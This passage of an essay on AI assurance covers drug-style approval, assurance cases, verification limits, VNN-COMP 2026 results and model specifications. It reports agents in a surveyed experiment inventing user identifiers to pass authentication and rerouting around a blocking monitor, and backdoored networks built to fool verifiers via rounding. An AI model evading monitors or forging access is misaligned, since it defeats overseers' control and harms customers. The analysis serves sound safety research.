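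**Withdrawal** stops a known harm from continuing. It also strengthens the other mechanisms, since a reviewer who can't refuse or revoke approval can only give advice. It works only if people can manage without the system, so a hospital needs a way to treat patients when its model is switched off. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies other people have downloaded.

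### Drugs with unknown mechanisms

Medicines regulators combine these mechanisms, and they often approve drugs that nobody fully understands. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still don't know exactly how it works. Regulators can approve such drugs because they judge them by their measured effects.

A company typically gives a new drug to a few dozen volunteers first, to find a tolerable dose. It then tries the drug on a few hundred patients with the disease. If the results are promising, it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger trial. Patients are assigned to the drug at random, and in a double-blind trial neither they nor the researchers know who got it until the trial ends.

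Suppose 1,000 patients take a new heart drug and 1,000 take a placebo. Over the trial, 100 patients in the first group and 150 in the second have a heart attack, or 10 and 15 percent. The standard error of the difference between two proportions p₁ and p₂, with n patients in each group, is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 2.9. The drug reduced heart attacks by 5 points, plus or minus 2.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

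Researchers can credit the drug without knowing how it works because the random draw ensures that the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. A hospital could test a learned diagnostic model the same way, by randomly assigning half of its wards to use the model and comparing patient outcomes between the two sets of wards. This would measure the combined effect of the model and the doctors who use it, which matters more to patients than the model's accuracy on a test set.

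Regulators also know that trials miss rare side effects. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably not appear in a trial that gives the drug to 1,000 patients. Regulators therefore continue to collect reports after approval, and they can add a warning, restrict the drug's use or withdraw it.

The case for drug-style approval is strongest for a model with fixed weights and one stated use, such as reading chest X-rays. A laboratory can confirm that a tablet made next year contains the same molecule as the tablets in the trial. A developer can likewise freeze a model's weights and confirm that a copy matches the tested version, but retraining produces a different model, which may need a new trial. Regulators approve a drug for a particular condition and dose, whereas customers use a general-purpose model for thousands of purposes. Some users also look for ways to defeat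 a model's safeguards, while patients do not try to stop their heart drugs from working.

### The assurance case

Under Bloomfield and Rushby's dependability perspective, a reviewer examines an assurance case, in which the developer sets out a main claim about a system, the smaller claims that support it, and the evidence for each. The developer also gives an argument for why the smaller claims together establish the main one.

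Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise referral letters so that nurses can decide which patients to see first. The danger is that a summary omits an urgent symptom. The hospital adds a simple guard, a program that searches each original letter for a list of alarming words and marks the letter for full reading if it finds one. The hospital's assurance case might look like this, with invented numbers:

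| Part of the case | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Nurses overlook at most 1 in 1,000 urgent referrals because of the summaries | The three claims below |
| Claim about the model | It omits the urgent symptom from at most 1% of urgent letters | Doctors checked 2,000 urgent letters and found 10 omissions |
| Claim about the guard | It fails to mark at most 5% of urgent letters | It missed 80 of the same 2,000 letters |
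| Claim about the nurses | They read every marked letter in full | Records from a four-week trial |

The argument is that a nurse overlooks an urgent referral only if the model omits the symptom and the guard fails to mark the letter. The hospital multiplies the two limits:

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

That is 1 in 2,000, comfortably within the main claim.

A good reviewer would challenge the multiplication, which assumes that the model and the guard fail independently. Both might miss a letter that describes a symptom in unusual words. In the worst case, the guard misses every letter that the model gets wrong, and nurses could overlook as many as 1 percent of urgent referrals, ten times the stated limit. The reviewer can ask how many of the 2,000 letters both missed. If they both missed four, or 1 in 500, the evidence contradicts the main claim even though each smaller claim looks sound.

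The reviewer should also ask whether the 2,000 letters resemble those the hospital will receive next year, and whether four weeks of records show what nurses do once they are used to the system. Because the hospital wrote the case and wants approval, the reviewer has to look for evidence it left out. A hospital that believed its assurance case too firmly could also remove the guard. De Millo and colleagues, in criticizing formal proof, warned of a similar mistake they called the "Titanic effect", in which designers who are sure that a system can't fail remove its safeguards, so that any failure is massive.

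### Separation of duties among AI agents

In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) builds institutional mechanisms into an AI system instead of placing human institutions around it. The system, called the Perseverance Composition Engine, uses several language-model agents to write documents. One agent, the Composer, drafts a text from sources. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and returns it if any claim lacks support. The Critic then scores the draft out of 100 without seeing the sources, and the draft goes back to the Composer if it scores below 85.

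A journal can ask human reviewers not to find out who wrote a paper, but it has to rely on them to comply. Waites gives the Critic agent no function that could open a source document, so keeping it from the sources doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction.

Waites reports that the system completed 327 of 474 tasks, at an average cost of 29 cents per completed task. The Corroborator judged 733 documents and labelled 381 (52 percent) as fabricated, meaning they contained at least one unsupported claim. In the 98 projects for which he could measure improvement, the Critic's score rose by an average of about 25 points from first draft to last.

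In one task, the Composer had to write a literature review from a search record that contained only titles, authors and snippets. Its first draft invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected it. The third draft accurately listed the material, and the Critic scored it at 28. In the fourth draft, the Composer refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives, and the score rose to 85.

These results show that such an organisation is cheap to run, but they are weak evidence that its structure makes it reliable. Tossing a coin for each document would produce the same nearly even split between supported and fabricated documents that Waites takes as a sign of real quality control. People would have to check a sample of the verdicts to find out how often the Corroborator was right. The rising scores are also weak evidence, because the system keeps revising a draft until the Critic gives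 it a high score.

Waites made no controlled comparison, such as with a single agent or a Critic that could read the sources, so the separation's contribution is unknown. All the agents used models from one family, Claude 4.5, so they may share blind spots that separate roles can't remove. The system also drafted the paper about itself, which Waites directed and corrected. He acknowledges these limits and presents the work as a reason to run controlled experiments.

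Even a well-designed organisation of agents would lack one of the institutional mechanisms, because an agent can't pay damages or lose a licence. Waites accepts that only people can take responsibility for a text. Some person or company still has to answer for what the agents produce.

### Audit and inspection of AI developers

Some laws now apply institutional mechanisms to the developers of the most capable models. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires these developers to evaluate their models and report serious incidents. It also allows the European Commission to demand documents, run its own evaluations and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers. Unlike new drugs, general-purpose models don't need a regulator's approval before release under the Act.

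California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who raise concerns, but it doesn't require an outside audit.

Other commitments are voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a developer, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. These evaluators can see things that an outside auditor would miss. Later that month six companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But the accord has no legal force, so it can't supply the enforcement power that Knowles and Richards consider necessary for public trust.

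## Can proof reach models of the size now in use?

Once developers have stated a property precisely, they can try to prove that a model has it. Katz and colleagues did this for collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000 weights each. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in 2020, and Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025 whose weights are public, has about a trillion. Critics doubt that proof can work for models this large, and some argue that it is mathematically impossible.

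### Why verification is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues showed in the Reluplex paper that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. A fast method for one such problem would yield fast methods for all of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists. In verification, the solution is a counterexample. Running the network once confirms it, but finding it may take a very long time.

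To prove that a problem is this hard, mathematicians translate a known hard problem into it. One such problem, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that translates 3-SAT puzzles into networks. In a simplified version, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true, and each clause becomes a penalty. The penalty for "A or not B or C" is

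ReLU(b − a − c)

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this equals 1 when B is true and A and C are false, the only case that breaks the clause. Otherwise it equals 0. The network also has to penalise values such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. Two ReLUs per variable are enough:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

This is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network's output y is the sum of all the penalties, so y is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied. The property "y is always greater than 0" therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that could always settle such properties quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

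The result concerns the worst case. It implies that as networks grow, any verifier will be too slow for some of them, unless a fast method exists after all. It doesn't imply that the networks people train are among these. In the competition, four verifiers solved all 100 of the benchmark's puzzles, which had up to 100 variables, with about 100 seconds allowed for each.

### Why cheap bounds loosen with depth

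Verifiers avoid much of the search by calculating bounds on each layer's values, but errors in the bounds can grow from layer to layer. A simple example omits the ReLUs and starts with two values a and b between −1 and 1. One layer computes s = a + b and d = a − b. The next computes (s + d)/2 and (s − d)/2, which equal a and b.

Interval arithmetic gives the interval [−2, 2] for s and d, and then for the two outputs. The output interval is twice as wide as the true range because the method treats s and d as independent. Every further pair of layers doubles the interval, so after 20 layers it is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as wide as the true range.

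Better methods express each value as a linear function of the inputs and would get this example exactly right. They lose precision at each ReLU that could be either on or off, because they replace its bent graph with straight lines above and below it. Wider bounds in one layer then leave more ReLUs undecided in the next.

Keeping more information can make proofs harder to scale. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) represents each value precisely, as a polynomial. It reports that in a transformer, the type of network behind language models, the number of terms grows so fast that the standard method can't get past one layer.

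### What verifiers managed in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which research teams run their verifiers on the same networks and properties. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94 percent) on a rented machine with one graphics processor. It found 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A selection of its results shows how little the success rate depends on size alone:

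| Network | Weights | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photo classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
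| VGGNet-16 photo classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In 2017, Reluplex took 50 hours on one ACAS Xu property and ran out of time on others. Three verifiers now solve each problem in the set in under two minutes.

VGGNet-16 was the largest network in the competition, but Kimi K2 is about 7,000 times larger. The 18 problems for VGGNet-16 ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel. The competition's transformers are closer in design to language models and were much harder to verify, even though their designers had cut them down to two or three layers and allowed each colour value to change by only 1/255 of its range.

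These success rates come from selected problems, so they don't estimate how often verification would work on ordinary inputs. The α,β-CROWN team itself proposed the transformer benchmark and several others. From the transformer benchmark, it had removed images that a basic method could easily verify and images for which an attack had found a counterexample. Participants also vote on which benchmarks count in the main track.

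Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but they may not all be correct. Nobody knows the right answers to these problems, and Ladner and colleagues penalise a false proof only if another team produces a valid counterexample. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. Users have to trust the verifier itself, because the competition doesn't yet require it to output a proof that a small checker could confirm, as Lean's kernel does for mathematics. The organisers list such proofs as a long-term goal.

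The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems without a penalty. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. This supports the claim that AI makes verifiers easier to write, but a verifier must still do the hard search when it runs.

### The network that actually runs

Most verifiers treat a network as if it calculated with real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds its results and the order of operations can change the answer. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0 because the computer rounds the 1 away, whereas 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. When a computer runs many operations in parallel, their order can change from one run to the next.

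Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find cases where two verifiers had accepted a property that didn't hold. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can put correct bounds on a network computed with exact arithmetic and still be wrong about the deployed network. They built networks whose harmful behaviour appears only under a particular order or precision of calculation, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't solve the problem, because the deployed network would still round.

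For an honestly trained network, engineers could allow for ordinary rounding by proving that the property holds with a margin. But a margin doesn't help against a supplier who deliberately hides a backdoor. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic as a possible remedy, since engineers can limit its rounding error in advance. The deployed model would have to use it too.

The VNN-COMP organisers met a similar problem. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke the stated conditions by a tiny amount, so two teams could both count as right when one proved a property and the other refuted it. In 2026 they required the inputs to meet the conditions exactly and ran every counterexample in the same software version.

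Verifiers also check a translated copy of the network. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note that ONNX, the usual exchange format, has no formal definition of what its operations mean. Its description of convolution, a basic step in image networks, is one sentence long. Engineers therefore need separate evidence that the mathematical model matches the machine, as Barwise argued for ordinary programs.

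### Agarwal's trilemma

Better software could narrow these gaps, but Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that some obstacles are permanent. Agarwal considers procedures that take an AI system and return "aligned" or "unaligned". A system counts as aligned if it scores highly enough on a formal objective that covers every possible input. An ideal procedure would have three properties:

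- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it never rejects an aligned system.
- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

Agarwal claims that a procedure can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed, but never all three. An exhaustive solver is sound and complete but may run for centuries. Interval bounds are sound and fast but fail to certify many good systems. A procedure that labels every system aligned is complete and fast, but it is worthless because it also passes misaligned systems.

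According to Agarwal's "semantic barrier", a sound and complete procedure can't be tractable. For ReLU networks, this follows from NP-completeness, on the usual assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. For systems that can carry out any computation, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

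The "statistical barrier" is the claim that a sound and tractable procedure can't be complete. Agarwal illustrates it with a system with a single parameter θ between 0 and 1. The system answers 1 if the input x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same answers except for inputs between those values. A verifier that never tests an input in that range can't tell them apart, so it has to reject both to remain sound, even though the first is aligned. After n queries, at least one untested gap is at least 1/(n + 1) wide, and the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems might lie inside it.

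### What the theorems leave open

The proof of the statistical barrier assumes that the verifier receives only the answers to its queries. But Agarwal's definition of a verification procedure gives the verifier access to the system. In the example, the verifier could read θ and compare it with 0.05, which would be sound, complete and almost instant. The theorem therefore limits outsiders who can only send inputs to a model, not developers who have its weights. Solvers work from the weights rather than from sampled inputs.

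Agarwal also claims that the two barriers are independent, so the statistical one would remain even if somebody found a fast method for NP-complete problems. This can't be true of the properties that Katz and colleagues studied, because such a method would settle all of them quickly, with no false certificates or wrongful rejections.

Rice's theorem applies to procedures that must give the right answer for every program. No procedure can decide for every program whether it sorts correctly, yet programmers have proved many sorting routines correct. Developers need only one system that is both useful and provable, and they can discard designs whose proofs fail. In Agarwal's terms, each good design they discard is a failure of completeness, but that may be acceptable.

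Agarwal also acknowledges that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. Such a model has a finite number of possible inputs, so someone could in principle check them all, but in practice there are far too many. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 pieces.

Agarwal tested the trilemma on a trained network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs, whose output was supposed to be at least 0.5 throughout a square region. Interval bounds certified a box covering 49 percent of the region but failed on one covering 64 percent. For the whole region, they guaranteed only that the output was at least 0.0002. The network was only 95 percent accurate on a grid of test points, so its output may fall below 0.5 in part of the region, in which case no sound verifier could certify all of it. A solver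 that splits cases could probably have determined whether the property holds, since such solvers have handled the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs. The experiment therefore shows the weakness of one crude method, interval bounds.

The NP-completeness result still holds. A sound verifier that has to handle every network will sometimes run too long or stop without an answer. How often that happens depends on the networks, and developers can choose or train networks that are easier to verify.

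### Networks trained for verification

In certified training, developers calculate bounds on the network's outputs during training and add a penalty when those bounds leave room for a wrong label. The finished network is then easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues include results for six such image classifiers, each tested on 10,000 images with 1,000 seconds allowed per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness. Four of the six show the pattern:

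| Network and images | Permitted change | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Standard width, TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Certified training works, but it greatly reduces accuracy. Ordinary networks exceed 95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The top two rows also show how the limits of verification can lower a larger network's certified accuracy. If every timeout had ended in a proof, the wider network would have reached about 75 percent certified accuracy and the standard one about 73. The wider network may therefore be more robust, even though the verifier could prove less about it.

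### Smaller verified components

Developers can also leave the large model unverified and prove properties of a small network used alongside it. In the competition's sentence benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies the embedding. One version recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other handles medical queries. For each test sentence, the benchmark's designers generated paraphrases, drew a box around their embeddings and asked whether the small network gives the right class everywhere in the box.

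Two verifiers settled all 1,080 problems and found counterexamples in 662. The verifiers could easily handle networks of this size, but the property usually failed, even though the designers had trained the networks to be robust within such boxes. A proof would have covered only the small network. The language model might still place a new paraphrase outside the box, where nothing has been proved. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this distance between a network's numbers and the objects they represent.

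Control systems avoid that gap because their inputs are already physical quantities. Two verifiers settled all 80 problems about a Lyapunov function for a simulated quadrotor drone, 68 of them with proofs. But that system has only 275 weights, and it uses a small neural network in place of the drone's real physics.

### Proofs that use a model's internals

Without information about how a network works, a verifier has to handle every undecided ReLU separately. Researchers who understand the network might find a shorter argument, often called a compact proof. For example, a small transformer might report the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Checking every input takes 64⁴, or almost 17 million, runs. If researchers discover that the network works by giving most attention to the largest number, they can compare the numbers in pairs, which takes 64², or 4,096, comparisons. They then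 have to bound the influence of everything their explanation leaves out, and the proof may fail if that influence is too large.

Zhang and colleagues have tried to combine interpretability with verification on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. Other researchers had examined individual sentences and identified two of its attention heads, components that determine which words the model draws on, as detectors of repeated names. Zhang and colleagues asked whether each head would keep its strongest attention on the same word if every number in the sentence's embedding changed slightly. For changes of up to 0.0005, they could certify this for one head in all 60 test sentences but for the other in only one sentence, a difference that individual examples had not revealed.

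Those results concern the model's first layer, where the bounds are mathematically proved. For deeper layers and the final output, Zhang and colleagues estimate part of the error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor. They call all their certificates sound, and a search of 450 cases found no counterexamples, but the certificates that rely on sampling aren't proved.

The certificates also weaken as models grow. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, the method certified 41 percent of cases. A search for counterexamples found none for 91 percent of cases, so as many as that might hold. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

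The permitted changes are also tiny. According to Zhang and colleagues' calibration, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different word. The certified region therefore contains no other sentence that a user could type. Proofs about attacks on a chatbot would have to cover vast numbers of different prompts.

### What would settle the question

None of the results above comes close to what would be the clearest success, a proof that a language model with billions of weights has a useful property for every prompt in a large, realistic set. The proof would have to cover the arithmetic the deployed model uses, and a small checking program would have to be able to confirm it.

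It would be easier to measure whether the largest provable network is growing faster than the models people deploy. VNN-COMP can't yet show this trend because its benchmarks and time limits change, but Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. Researchers could test the same property, with the same time limit, on transformers of increasing size. They would also need to report how much accuracy each network lost to certified training. If the loss remains as large as it is on CIFAR-10, few developers will accept it for a general-purpose model, even if verifiers become fast enough.

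## Can the behaviour that matters be written down?

Even if verifiers could prove or disprove any formal property of any model within a second, developers would still have to specify the property. Such verifiers would help a great deal if people can state the behaviour they care about, but much less if they can state only a rough substitute.

### Where verified software still fails

In the reactor accident that Shaw retells, the computer had to leave all "controlled variables" as they were after a fault. The engineers and the programmers read that phrase differently, and formulas make the difference plain. Let the fault occur at time t₀, and let V(t) be the valve setting and T(t) the temperature at time t. The programmers' version was

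V(t) = V(t₀) for every later t

The engineers wanted

T(t) = T(t₀) for every later t

and the same for the pressure. With the catalyst valve open, a program that obeys the programmers' formula lets the reactor heat up, which breaks the engineers' formula.

The accident is an argument for formal statements. Both groups could accept an English sentence that they understood differently, whereas a formula has to contain either V or T. An engineer who read "V(t) = V(t₀)" might have objected before anyone built the controller. But this works only if someone who knows the chemistry reads the formula.

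Some relevant knowledge is never written down. Shaw visited a chemical plant that had installed a central control room for monitoring data from the whole plant. The room gave operators less control than the company expected. Experienced operators had been anticipating trouble from a smell or a change of sound as they walked around, and the instruments recorded neither. Nobody could have written those signals into a requirement without first discovering that the operators used them.

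Shaw also describes an engineer whose software measured wafers in a semiconductor factory. When he changed some data that the software collected only for internal use, other teams complained because their programs had come to depend on it. Even fixing a bug could cause trouble if other programs had already compensated for the error.

Proved software tends to fail at boundaries like these. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined several formally verified distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate over a network. They found serious bugs, mostly where verified code relied on a false assumption about the unverified code it interacted with. Some of the other bugs were in the specifications.

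Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, are a more encouraging case. In a 2011 study, Xuejun Yang and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. They found bugs in every compiler they tested. In CompCert, a formally verified compiler, they found bugs only in parts that the proof didn't cover. But a compiler has an unusually clear specification, because the translated program must behave as the source program does. The developers of a pedestrian detector have no source program to compare it with.

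### Robust but wrong

A robustness specification doesn't have to define what an image shows, but it still assumes that changes below the chosen limit never alter what people see.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested that assumption on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Let f(x) be the classifier's answer for an image x, and O(x) the digit that people see in it. Research on robustness had concentrated on small changes that alter f(x) but not O(x). Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes from x to x* with the opposite effect:

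O(x*) ≠ O(x) but f(x*) = f(x)

For example, suppose someone turns a 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels, and the classifier still labels it a 3. If a proof of robustness around the original 3 covers the new image, it guarantees that the classifier will get the new image wrong.

To make these images, a program took a digit and searched the data for the nearest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then changed each pixel of the original by at most 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, to bring it closer to that image. The program altered 100 digits, and one of the researchers altered another 50 by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. For 37 percent of the program's images and 88 percent of the handmade ones, at least 70 percent of the people who labelled the image agreed on a new digit.

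Tramèr and colleagues gave the same images to a classifier from earlier research that came with a proof that it labels at least 87 percent of the test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's images, the classifier kept the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only 63 percent of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time. The proof contained no mistake, but the property it established counted the original label as correct even for images in which people now saw another digit.

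Training for robustness made these errors more common. On images where a change of at most 0.3 had altered people's answers, an ordinary network agreed with people 33 percent of the time, while a network trained to withstand changes of that size never did. Tramèr and colleagues explain that the digits in MNIST are so neatly centred and straightened that the data contain hardly any borderline images. A classifier can therefore ignore differences that matter to people and still score well on the standard test.

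The obvious remedy is to lower the limit on the size of the changes. The certified photo classifiers in the 2026 verification competition had to withstand changes of only 1/255 to 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case where a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print, and others where changes of 25/255 or 32/255 altered what people saw in small photographs. Present-day proofs mostly stay below the sizes known to cause such problems, but this may not last if better methods allow proofs for larger changes. A low limit also isn't a complete remedy, because networks trained to withstand changes below 0.1 in images of digits were still worse than an ordinary network at noticing altered digits.

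Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a definition of "small" that would solve this problem is as hard as the original task. They call a distance measure aligned with people's judgement if two images of the same digit are always closer together than two images of different digits. Anyone with such a measure could classify every image using one labelled example of each digit, by choosing the nearest example. So writing down the ideal robustness property for pedestrians would first require a perfect way to recognise them.

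### Harm in the physical world

Guaranteed safe AI is a framework that pairs a world model with a safety specification. Its critics object, much as Fetzer did, that proofs are about symbols, whereas the harms people fear most from AI happen to people and their surroundings. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. The verification ruled out certain faults in the program, but it couldn't rule out a defective transistor or guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

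Hatfield-Dodds doubted that anyone could soon prove a DNA sequence harmless, because biology is much harder to model than a landing. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, which had about 2 billion atoms and was chosen for its simplicity. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to cause harm.

Misinformation may be even harder to specify, because a chatbot's developer can't know whether a user will forget a reply or put it in a political speech. The word "misleading" also has no definition that a solver could use. For example, a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone attaches the wrong date to it.

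Supporters of provable safety reply that physicists already have formal laws for nearly everything people ordinarily encounter, and that engineers have reliable models of fluids, circuits and materials. But engineers rely heavily on measurement to build those models. Nobody can start from the laws of particle physics and work out in detail how water freezes under pressure. The reply is convincing for machines designed to be predictable, but much less convincing for people.

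A stronger reply is that developers can choose narrower properties, such as that a DNA synthesiser must not make known pathogens. Biologists have to list those pathogens, though, and the list won't include one that nobody has described yet.

In software, narrow properties are the easiest to specify. For example, a programmer can specify that her program never reveals a cryptographic key, whatever messages it receives. It is far harder to specify that the program never damages anyone else's system, because it might send a distant database a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug. To exclude that, the specification would have to describe every system the program could reach, including any undiscovered bugs.

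Defenders can therefore state what must remain true of the thing they are protecting, even if they can't list every way an AI system might attack it. ARIA's cybersecurity projects benefit from this. The approach helps little against bad advice or manipulation, because the thing to protect is then a person's judgement.

### Building systems that are easier to specify

Developers could also build systems whose tasks are easier to state. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) favour specialised modules that offer a few well-defined services. Their example is SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Researchers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades because it does only one thing. Engineers can also give a specialised module only the access it needs. A model that classifies images needs no internet connection,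 so even a hacked version could do only limited harm.

This approach has drawbacks, since customers buy general-purpose models partly because one model can do so many things. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also concede that some narrow tasks, such as translation, email drafting and content recommendation, are extremely hard to specify. They treat a formal specification as a program that decides whether any other program is acceptable. One reason some tasks are hard to specify is that even the shortest such program may be too long for people to write. When it is, they argue that people should instead specify how the system is governed.

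Enforcing narrow rules can also fail to produce the result people want. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a monitor blocked as many as 94 percent of the unsafe actions of AI agents carrying out customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly. They invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks, or found another unsafe route when the monitor blocked the first. This was a single experiment, but it shows why a rule about each action is a poor substitute for a rule about the whole task.

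### Guidelines in ordinary language

Developers of general-purpose models now write long guidelines for them. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Developers use such documents to train and evaluate models.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, divided the Model Spec into 405 rules. Some set firm limits, while others give defaults or criteria for grey areas, and the document adds worked examples. Each section has one of five authority levels, and the higher level prevails in a conflict:

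| Authority level, highest first | Rules |
|---|---|
| Root | 190 |
| System | 15 |
| Developer | 5 |
| User | 87 |
| Guideline | 108 |

Anthropic's constitution also contains hard constraints, but it relies more on explaining values and leaving the model to exercise judgement.

Testers measure adherence by writing prompts that bear on particular rules, collecting a model's answers and having other models judge them. OpenAI has published a set of prompts and a procedure for this. *BMMS* (2026) compares models from both companies on both documents. Two Claude models broke the Model Spec's hard constraints at rates of 19.5 and 19.1 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-4o broke them 1.9 times as often. GPT-4o is more than a year older than the version of the Model Spec in the test, which might explain its higher rate. But the newer GPT-5.5 still broke them more often than the Claude models, at a rate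 about halfway between theirs and GPT-4o's.

Every model in the comparison scored better on Anthropic's constitution than on the Model Spec, including models from companies that had written neither. The constitution must therefore be easier to comply with, at least as these tests measure compliance. The scores don't show whether this is because it is clearer, less demanding, or so vague that judges rarely find a violation.

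### Stress tests of the Model Spec

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for situations in which a guideline gives poor guidance. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forced a choice between the two values, along with versions in which the user clearly favoured one of them. One user, for example, wants a paragraph for a board meeting that promises a 50 percent saving from moving to the cloud, with no caveats.

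This produced more than 410,000 requests, which 12 models answered. Another model rated how strongly each answer favoured each value, on a scale from 0 to 6. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement on a request as the standard deviation of the 12 ratings for whichever value divided the models more. They expected models to disagree most where the guidelines the models were trained on were unclear.

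They then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three judges, all of them language models, voted on each answer. An answer was flagged if the majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row below covers 1,000 requests:

| Requests | No answer flagged | All five answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
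| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

All five answers were flagged for 9.7 percent of requests at the highest levels of disagreement, against 0.7 percent at the lowest. When five very different answers all fail, the document may leave no acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues found that rules conflict in this way when users request information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses. Helping breaks a safety rule, and refusing breaks the rule to assume that users mean well.

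In other cases, the wording was open to interpretation. Two models took opposite positions on whether a company should charge less in poorer regions, and both broke the rule to take an objective point of view. It isn't clear what an objective answer would be. The Model Spec could also be too loose. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested safer ways to stay protected and others offered no alternative, yet the judges rated all the answers compliant.

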